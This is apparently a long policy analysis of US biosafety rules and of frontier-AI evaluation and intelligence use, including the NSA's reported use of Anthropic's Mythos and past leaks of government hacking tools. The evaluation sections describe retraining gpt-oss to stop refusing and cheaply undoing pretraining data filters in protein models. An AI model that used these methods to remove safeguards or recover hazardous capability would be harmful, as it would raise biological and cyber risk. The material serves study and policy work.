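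The second case involved no bad intent. Dugway Proving Ground, an army test site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, irradiated them to kill them, and supplied them to laboratories developing and testing detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that its samples contained live spores. A Pentagon review in July found that live material had gone to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over about a decade. The count later rose above 190 as investigators traced samples that the first recipients had shared.

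More than half of the batches that Dugway still had in stock contained live spores. The radiation had not killed all the spores, and the checks that followed were not sensitive enough to detect the survivors. The recipients had handled the samples without the protection they would have used for live anthrax, because the sender had told them that the spores were dead. Nobody became ill, although some workers took antibiotics as a precaution. The mistake went undetected for years because each laboratory trusted the same faulty check.

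### Who reviews the reviewers

After the Dugway disclosure, the Pentagon stopped its laboratories from shipping inactivated anthrax and put the army in charge of biosafety at all of them. Congress had already tightened the rules on access to dangerous germs in 2002.

Treaty compliance is a separate matter, and each department handles its own. The Department of Homeland Security has a compliance review group of senior officials, with a supporting office that checks whether proposed biological projects comply with the convention. The Defense Department had set up a similar group by 2001. These reviews are an improvement on the 1990s, when some classified projects ran without the National Security Council staff's full knowledge.

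Tucker objects that a department's lawyers may come under pressure to find loopholes for projects that bring the department money and prestige. He would prefer a board drawn from several departments, including the State Department, which interprets arms control treaties, along with detailed reports to the congressional intelligence committees. He concedes that officials from different agencies could still collude, especially in great secrecy. The main civilian advisory board on risky biology, announced in 2004, could not provide this oversight because its mandate excluded research classified from the start.

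### The rules on pathogen research since May 2025

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful. It also suspended projects that might fall into that category. About 40 projects remained on hold in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

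The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, set the permanent rules. It covers any biological agent and replaces four earlier policies, which gave special attention to listed germs or to those that might cause a pandemic. It lists seven outcomes, such as helping a germ spread, making it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that could seriously damage society and either aims at one of these outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing it.

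Work that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single review body made up of officials and outside experts. The body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, and its job is to ensure that the project does not become forbidden research. Agency heads can ask for a decision within 30 days if the project is critical to national security. On its face, this fast track shortens the review but does not lift the ban. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

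Under the policy, an agency that wanted to repeat Jefferson would have to explain why a strain that might defeat a vaccine posed no serious danger to society, though it could ask the reviewers to weigh the benefit to future vaccines. Clear Vision and Bacchus would probably fall outside the policy because neither altered a germ, so only the treaty reviews would cover a new bomblet.

The rules also depend on federal funding. A university that receives it must report privately funded work of this kind, but a company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping private research would require a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that there is no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable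 penalties. The main exception is the law on who may hold and transfer listed germs and toxins.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The tuberculosis projects partly support her view, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also reports concern that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for new outbreaks.

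Much of the system is unfinished. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new reviews are in place. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, has separately proposed in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to extend its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

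### Training an AI model to find its worst case

An evaluator who trains an AI model to be more dangerous faces a question much like Jefferson's, which is what an enemy could do with something that already exists. The question is most pressing for open-weight models, because an attacker can retrain them and the developer cannot recall them.

OpenAI ran such a study before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared the results with those of human experts, rival open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that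 the company had rated below its "High" danger level.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest, but the two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. Retraining barely improved the model's hacking skill, and no model in the comparison could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, but only slightly, and OpenAI released the model.

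The developer was testing its own model, though SecureBio ran some of the biology tests. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training data might have drawn more capability out of the model. They did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those could do, which would overstate how much gpt-oss added to the danger.

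Comparing a new model with what is already available has a more basic problem. Each open-weight model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a series of such releases could reach a serious level of danger without any one release that anyone would have stopped. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend also looking at absolute danger. The hacking result was also soon out of date, as OpenAI's closed models showed on the Zero Energy range a little over a year later.

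Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built several language models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and AISI. They removed text on hazardous biology from the training data of some models and left it in for another. The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology and were just as good at everything else the researchers measured. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with protections added after training.

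The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone included it with the question. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined supplying this information with retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, which carried little risk because they were small and deliberately much less capable than the best models of the time.

Specialised biological models are a harder case. Protein language models learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and researchers use them to predict how a change will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave data on viruses out of the training data as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. Seven of the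 twelve researchers are at AISI, and they used a British public supercomputer.

Researchers trained a well-known type of protein model at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested all the versions on the same prediction tasks. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The gap grew with model size. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data and recovered almost all the lost ability, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

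The two studies seem to disagree about whether filtering lasts mostly because they measured it differently. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, all of them much weaker. Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost to an attacker, and estimated that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker had suitable data and knew how to use it. They left the work of finding data out of their own estimate because most of what a protein model needs is already public. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may hold up better in much larger models.

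The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model once, used a single design and stopped training earlier than its original developers had. They also measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model.

Maiwald and colleagues created a small hazard, and their findings give developers and regulators who rely on filtering a reason to control access to the model or the data as well. The retrained models only matched versions that had never been filtered, so a thief would have gained little beyond what was already possible with public material. The team still withheld the models, the data and the retraining code. A government that trained the best available biological model on secret pathogen data would come much closer to the "what-if" studies that Parker ruled out, and it would then have to guard a model that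 no outsider could have made.

### Who may do this work

Outsiders need the developer's permission to retrain a closed model, but not an open-weight one. AISI has done such work in Britain with academic and nonprofit partners.

The July 2026 US policy places few limits on such work. Federal money may pay for purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. CAISI, a national laboratory or a university could therefore train a model on pathogen data without going to the new review body. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives that group no power to approve or stop a project. The rules on holding dangerous germs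 do not restrict this work either, since they cover physical organisms and toxins.

A federally funded evaluator can train a model until it proposes a more dangerous virus, but cannot use the money to make the virus and find out whether it works. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It also means that the worst-case score will remain a prediction. An evaluator can test the model's predictions about harmless proteins, but then has to judge how far the same skill would extend to a pathogen.

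## The NSA as tester and user of frontier models

Unlike CAISI and AISI, the NSA could use a hacking model in its own operations, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting the US government's classified ones. It has also had a leading part in judging new models since June 2026, so it may want to use the models it judges.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce leads none of the work.

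The benchmark measures a model's hacking ability, and a model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other offices, none of which can veto it. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold, although Defense One takes it to mean deciding which models meet it. Under either reading, the director largely controls which models the order covers. The order would not cover a model that could design pathogens but could not hack.

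Developers have no say in the designation. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may receive the model well before the public does, and the order does not specify whether the government's access ends when the partners' access begins. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, hours before a planned signing. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period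 because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

In section 3, only the word "use" could limit what the NSA does with a model it receives. The section makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, "use, and nondisclosure". A requirement on use could restrict the agency to measuring the model, or merely bar it from copying the developer's methods. The surveillance act's testing clause, by contrast, specifies who may see the results and when they must destroy them.

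The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the review as time for agencies to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". Looking for offensive applications is a normal way to measure a threat, but a buyer assessing a weapon would do the same. Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA could therefore receive a model for review under the order while the memorandum directed it to get such models into use.

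Section 3 also disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute. The disclaimer applies only to that section and does not limit the government's other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

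The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. No published rule obliged OpenAI to agree to the request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its main products, so its agreement is weak evidence that the arrangement is voluntary.

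### What the government has not published

*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and that the White House does not plan to release it. According to Axios, companies may submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms, and the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

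De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, listed what a developer, a customer or a member of Congress still could not find out:

- what makes a model "covered"
- when the 30 days start and what happens when they run out
- how the government chooses early partners (roughly 100 organisations had access by August, with no published criteria)
- how a developer can appeal
- what the government will tell the public

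De Mooy accepts that the government must keep some technical detail secret. But for decades the government has published the encryption-key lengths that trigger export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified, so it can publish a threshold without revealing the test. None of the five questions concerns what the NSA may do with a model during or after the review, and the government has not published that either.

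The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was also unclear who had been able to read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to AISI, which depends on American developers for most of the models it tests.

### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the only model with a detailed public account of the NSA's access. In April 2026 the company restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders early access to find and fix flaws. At the time, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after the company had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

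| Date (2026) | Event or report | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | The NSA is using Mythos Preview | Two unnamed sources |
| Early June | About six Anthropic engineers are working inside the NSA, which is using Mythos for offensive work | Unnamed sources |
| 11 June | Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" | A senator, repeating what he understood the NSA's director to have told him |
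| 12 June | Export controls lead Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and its general-use sibling, Fable 5 | The company and the government |
| 19 June | Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose Mythos | One unnamed person |
| August | The NSA is testing Mythos against the networks of rival states | Unnamed current and former officials |
| August | The NSA wants access to "all the models" | Its deputy director, speaking in public |

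The first report, Axios' *Scoop*, did not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for flaws. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the story, and the NSA did not respond to either outlet. The access is no longer in much doubt, because the senator's remark and the correction that followed both assumed that the NSA had used Mythos.

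#### Reported offensive use

The evidence for offensive use is weaker than the number of headlines suggests, because most of them summarise one Financial Times article from early June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and Semafor report that the agency is using the model offensively, whereas Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that the agency had begun to explore such use. All three rely on the same unnamed sources.

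The Financial Times, as quoted by The Canary, reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with active operations. One person close to the situation predicted that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. Somebody close to Anthropic defended the work by arguing that the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack.

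According to Curry, the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then to test Microsoft's software, and then for offence. This looks like mission creep away from the defensive purpose of Project Glasswing, but the NSA's job includes hacking foreign networks. Unlike the FBI, which said it had used Pegasus only for testing, the NSA never publicly promised to limit Mythos in that way. Whether the agency exceeded a purpose limit depends on its terms with Anthropic, which neither side has published. Anthropic is known to have refused the Pentagon two uses, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither covers breaking into a foreign government's computers.

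#### The test on classified networks

At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for mandatory testing of new models. He said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". The Economist printed the quotation on 14 June, and within about a week people on social media had turned it into a claim that an AI had hacked the NSA.

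Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said it would be a mistake to read the remark literally and that he should have added caveats. Joshi later posted that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The work had been a red-team exercise, in which authorised staff attack their own organisation's networks to find weaknesses, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

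Coverage of the correction introduced new errors. Joshi had supposed that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presented this as established fact. It also dated the test to 11 June, the day Warner spoke about it, and suggested that the result explained the following day's export controls. That explanation does not fit Anthropic's account, in which the only concern the government had described to the company was a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. Four days after Joshi's first clarification, the Express Tribune ran Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) under a subheading that still attributed the disputed words to Rudd.

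The evidence supports the narrower claim that NSA testers used Mythos on classified networks and found weaknesses. The NSA has not disclosed how many networks they entered, how much the human testers contributed or how long the work took. Nobody outside the government can compare the exercise with the Zero Energy test, for which AISI published the results and their limitations.

#### Losing and regaining access

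The export controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The official who corrected Warner's account also told Joshi that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. A person who spoke to Defense One thought the agency might keep earlier versions under prior arrangements. If both were right, different groups of NSA staff had access under at least two sets of terms, and the red teams' access was easier to lose. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

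#### Tests against rivals' networks

In August The New York Times reported that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Officials said it was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating whether the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described "critical tests" of the model's potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left government said that stopping the tests would have been "unilateral disarmament".

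The former official was describing a weapon the country would be giving up, but the tests could have taken several forms. The NSA might have given Mythos information it already held about a foreign network and asked for likely weak points, or it might have built a replica of the network. It might also have sent the model into the real network, which would be an intrusion whatever the agency called it. It is unclear from the reports which of these it did. "Experimental" may also describe the tool's maturity rather than its purpose, since an agency can run an experimental operation.

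Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and intended to use that access, Defense One reported. He did not name the models the agency already uses or say whether a developer had supplied an unreleased one. Kosiba promised that people would check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law and agency rules. That does limit spying on Americans, but US law gives the NSA wide freedom to spy on foreign governments, so legal compliance alone would not confine a model to testing.

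### British intelligence and the AI Security Institute

Axios also reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts "have said they have access to the model through the country's AI Security Institute". Axios does not name the agency, quote the statement or explain what the access involved, so little can be concluded from this sentence alone. The obvious counterpart is GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Its defensive branch, the National Cyber Security Centre, already advises AISI on its cyber ranges.

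The access could therefore mean that the centre's staff sat in on tests or read the results, which would be ordinary defensive work. It could also mean that GCHQ's operators sent their own requests to Mythos through AISI's account. In that case, a model lent for testing would have reached an intelligence service through AISI, even though the institute runs no operations itself. A developer would need to know which of these happened before deciding what to lend.

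AISI could not guarantee the access, whatever it was. Straight Arrow News reported that the June export controls cut off the institute along with other foreign users, and in September Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1. No public evidence connects that refusal with British intelligence.

### Spy agencies against the Commerce Department

The executive order followed an argument inside the administration over who should test models. In May, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role. Defense One (2026) reported that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community.

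CAISI announced its latest testing agreements on 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department took the details off its website within a week. According to Lawfare, the Washington Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Before the order came out, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* judged that the administration preferred the intelligence community to lead.

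A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried it out. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the report. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but asked that CAISI keep testing alongside it and publish its findings as far as possible. One of his reasons was that American businesses could use CAISI's public reports to avoid unsafe products. Those reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

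In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also pointed out that the centre had no permanent leader, after the administration removed the researcher Collin Burns in April, four days after he started the job. CAISI has kept its agreements with developers, but it now has less influence over the rules and less freedom to publish its findings.

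The NSA's role seems to have grown beyond what the order describes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and "occasionally slows" them. It also reports that "the administration", not the NSA, has rejected or pulled back several models. The article names neither the models nor its sources, so it is unclear whether these include the models withdrawn in June. If officials have blocked other models in secret, section 3's disclaimer means very little in practice.

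### The argument for joint roles

Supporters of the NSA as a tester point first to its skill. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to attack the best models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. Booz Allen's comparison showed how much good agent software matters, so professional hackers will probably get closer than other testers to the limit of what a model can do.

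Sceptics can reply that a civilian body can borrow this skill, as AISI did when it built Zero Energy. CAISI also has a head start over the intelligence agencies in testing models. But the best operators may not want to spend their careers as visiting advisers, and an agency that lends staff can recall them in a crisis.

The NSA also knows things that it cannot easily share. To judge whether a model would help China break into an American network, a tester should know how Chinese hackers work and what weaknesses the network has. CAISI can test in classified settings, which partly solves this problem, but sharing secrets with another agency increases the number of people who could leak them. The red-team exercise is a good example of work that belongs at the NSA, which protects the networks being tested and so had the consent and knowledge it needed.

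An agency that both tests a model and fixes classified networks can also start repairs the same day the model finds weaknesses in them. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, though he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

The most practical argument for letting the NSA test these models is that it will get them anyway. It can buy them, and Trump's June memorandum directs it to. Barring it from testing would not keep Mythos out of its operations, and might only leave the government's best hackers out of the reviews. Separating the roles of tester and user would therefore not prevent offensive use, but this argument does not answer the other reasons for separation, which concern the honesty of the test and the terms on which developers lend their models.

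### The argument for separation

An agency that wants to use a model has a stake in the result of the review. Designating a model as covered can give the NSA up to 30 days of access before any outside defender gets the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so one copy running continuously could complete about 46 such runs in 30 days, and an agency can run many copies. Real networks have defenders and would take longer, but a month is still long enough for operations as well as tests.

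The same interest could affect what the agency reports. An evaluator who finds that a model is very good at breaking into one kind of foreign system may prefer that nobody else learns this, including the people who defend similar systems at home. Supporters can reply that the NSA also has to protect American networks from the same attacks and that the order requires it to consult CISA. But CISA could hardly object to a finding it had never seen, and in April it did not have Mythos.

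The NSA has faced this conflict before. In 2006 NIST published several methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs, and one of them came from the NSA. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. In 2013 The New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had built in the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later dropped it. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016. It created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019, but one director still oversees both missions.

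The same problem has now come up with encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared that China might steal the work. They had a good defensive reason for secrecy, since a public warning could have led others to look for the same weaknesses before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems.

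A codebreaking agency would also benefit from keeping such a weakness secret. The talks began in the summer, and the NSA issued its public warning and instructions to companies at the start of December. VandeHei reports that this was sooner than the companies expected, which counts in the agency's favour. The episode doesn't show that the NSA put spying ahead of defence, but outsiders would have had no way to tell if it had, because the same officials controlled the information throughout.

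Developers' trust is harder to assess. A company might refuse to lend a reduced-safeguard model to an agency that could use it against a foreign customer, or it might hand over a weaker version. So far the large American developers have done neither. Anthropic reportedly placed engineers inside the NSA while it was suing the Pentagon, and companies took their concerns about encryption to the agency. Their cooperation may partly reflect the export controls and the money in government contracts. Foreign developers have more reason to worry, and a European or Chinese company would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to an American spy agency. A civilian tester might persuade some of them to share their models, but only if it did not pass the models on.

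Secrecy is the drawback that has already appeared. The NSA's *News & Highlights* lists defensive advice, including May guidance on securing software that connects AI agents to tools, but such advice does not give other researchers test results to check. Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, for example, depended on published scores. The public learned of the NSA's most important known test of the same model from a senator's disputed memory of a conversation, which an unnamed official corrected through a journalist's social media account.

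## How capabilities held by governments escape

The NSA now has a leading role in evaluating frontier models, and it has already lost many of its own hacking tools. Any agency that tests a dangerous capability has to guard it, along with whatever the tests produce. Hacking tools have escaped when outsiders stole them, when insiders published or sold them, and when buyers passed them on. AI models can escape in the same ways, and they can also do harm outside the test without anyone stealing them.

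### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had tools belonging to the Equation Group, the name security companies use for hackers they link to the NSA. It tried to auction the tools, attracted few bids and published them in batches instead. The April 2017 batch included EternalBlue, an exploit that let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything.

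Microsoft had issued a patch a month before the NSA's EternalBlue tool leaked in April 2017, but many organisations had not installed it. In May WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to reach more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware, spread from Ukraine through companies around the world. A White House estimate put its damage at $10 billion. NotPetya used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue to spread, so the NSA's tool accounts for only part of that damage. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

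Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* describes EternalBlue as stolen, which is the usual view, but an insider may have helped. The same month the group appeared, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files. He went to prison for keeping them, but prosecutors never charged him with giving them to anyone.

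In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked group had been using versions of some of the tools even earlier, since March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack. Any use against a live target carries this risk, because the target can record the attack and copy it. Testing only on an isolated range avoids the risk.

### The CIA's Vault 7 files

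In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, thousands of internal documents about the CIA's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the unit that built them, had copied the files in the spring of 2016 and later left the agency. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered his possession of child sexual abuse images.

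A CIA task force investigated what had gone wrong. Senator Wyden released a redacted part of its October 2017 report in 2020. The task force called day-to-day security in the unit "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on removable drives. It did not restrict most of its sensitive cyber weapons to staff who needed them, and users could access old data indefinitely. The task force concluded that the unit had prioritized building weapons over protecting its own systems.

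The CIA could not tell how much data it had lost because the system kept no adequate record of what its users did. Estimates ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year after it happened. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had quietly passed the files to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known.

WikiLeaks published mostly documentation from Vault 7 and held back most of the working code, which probably explains why the leak did not lead to an attack like WannaCry. It did expose the CIA's methods to any target that read the files.

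### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Governments can lose a capability through a supplier even if their own security is perfect. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

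Williams signed contracts for the sales that also paid him periodically for continuing support. Prosecutors put the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million along with a house, watches and jewellery. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. The broker advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government.

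Williams's seniority also helped hide the thefts. He ran Trenchant's investigation into a suspected leak himself and fired another employee over it (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). That employee told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat and had never had access to the exploits in question. Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he was likely to pass a security check.

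Uren nonetheless argues that governments should go on buying from such companies. The NSA saves its exploits for important, long-term targets and will not want to share them with the FBI, which may have to explain its methods in court. Many smaller agencies need exploits but lack the staff to develop them. He expects governments to demand better personnel security instead, and concedes that intelligence agencies arguably leak less than companies do. His argument is weaker for testing, because an agency that only wants to know what an exploit can do needs no stock of its own and could send its staff to an organisation that already has one.

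### The Coruna iPhone kit

Coruna is a collection of 23 exploits that combine into five complete ways of breaking into an iPhone. It works on versions of Apple's software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it through three sets of users in 2025:

- In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets.
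- In the summer, suspected Russian spies planted it on Ukrainian websites.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance sites, where it looked for cryptocurrency wallets and banking details.

Google does not know how the kit passed between the groups, though it suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. It retrieved all of it from the criminals' sites, and learned that the kit was probably called Coruna because they had once deployed a debugging version with the internal code names left readable. The last group also used Coruna far less selectively than the first, since thieves profit from more targets and spies limit theirs to stay hidden.

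Nextgov reports that the security company iVerify thinks Coruna was very likely developed by or for the US government, though its co-founder, Rocky Cole, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". The evidence is circumstantial. The code is professional and contains extensive notes in native-level English, but developers in several other countries could also have written it. Two of its exploits use flaws that also featured in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that Russian officials blamed on the NSA. That accusation is unproven, and Apple fixed both flaws in 2023, after the campaign came to light, so other developers could have studied them. Williams's sales are one way American exploits could have reached Russian buyers, but the Justice Department did not name the components he stole.

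Apple fixed the flaw behind Coruna's newest browser exploit in January 2024, almost two years before Google found the criminals using it. WannaCry likewise spread two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. A leaked exploit therefore keeps doing harm as long as people leave their devices out of date.

### What carries over to testing

The NSA, the CIA and Trenchant's customers wanted these tools for operations, not tests. Whoever built Coruna, its first known user also used it in operations. Operations expose tools more than tests do, because targets can capture the tools and officers in several places may need them at short notice. An agency also has a reason to keep operational tools for years, whereas a tester can delete a tool when the test ends.

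To steal the tools, Schulte and Williams needed access, a way to take a copy and colleagues who did not notice. A test laboratory can offer all three, even if the tools are never used in operations. The anthrax that reached the public in 2001 probably came from defensive work. The cases also suggest caution about relying on a government's general competence, since the NSA and the CIA lost tools despite being among the most experienced keepers of secrets in the world. A civilian evaluator may still do better, but only if it holds less material, keeps it for less time or gives fewer people access.

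### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict its AI model Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day the company announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documentation, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity went beyond that environment.

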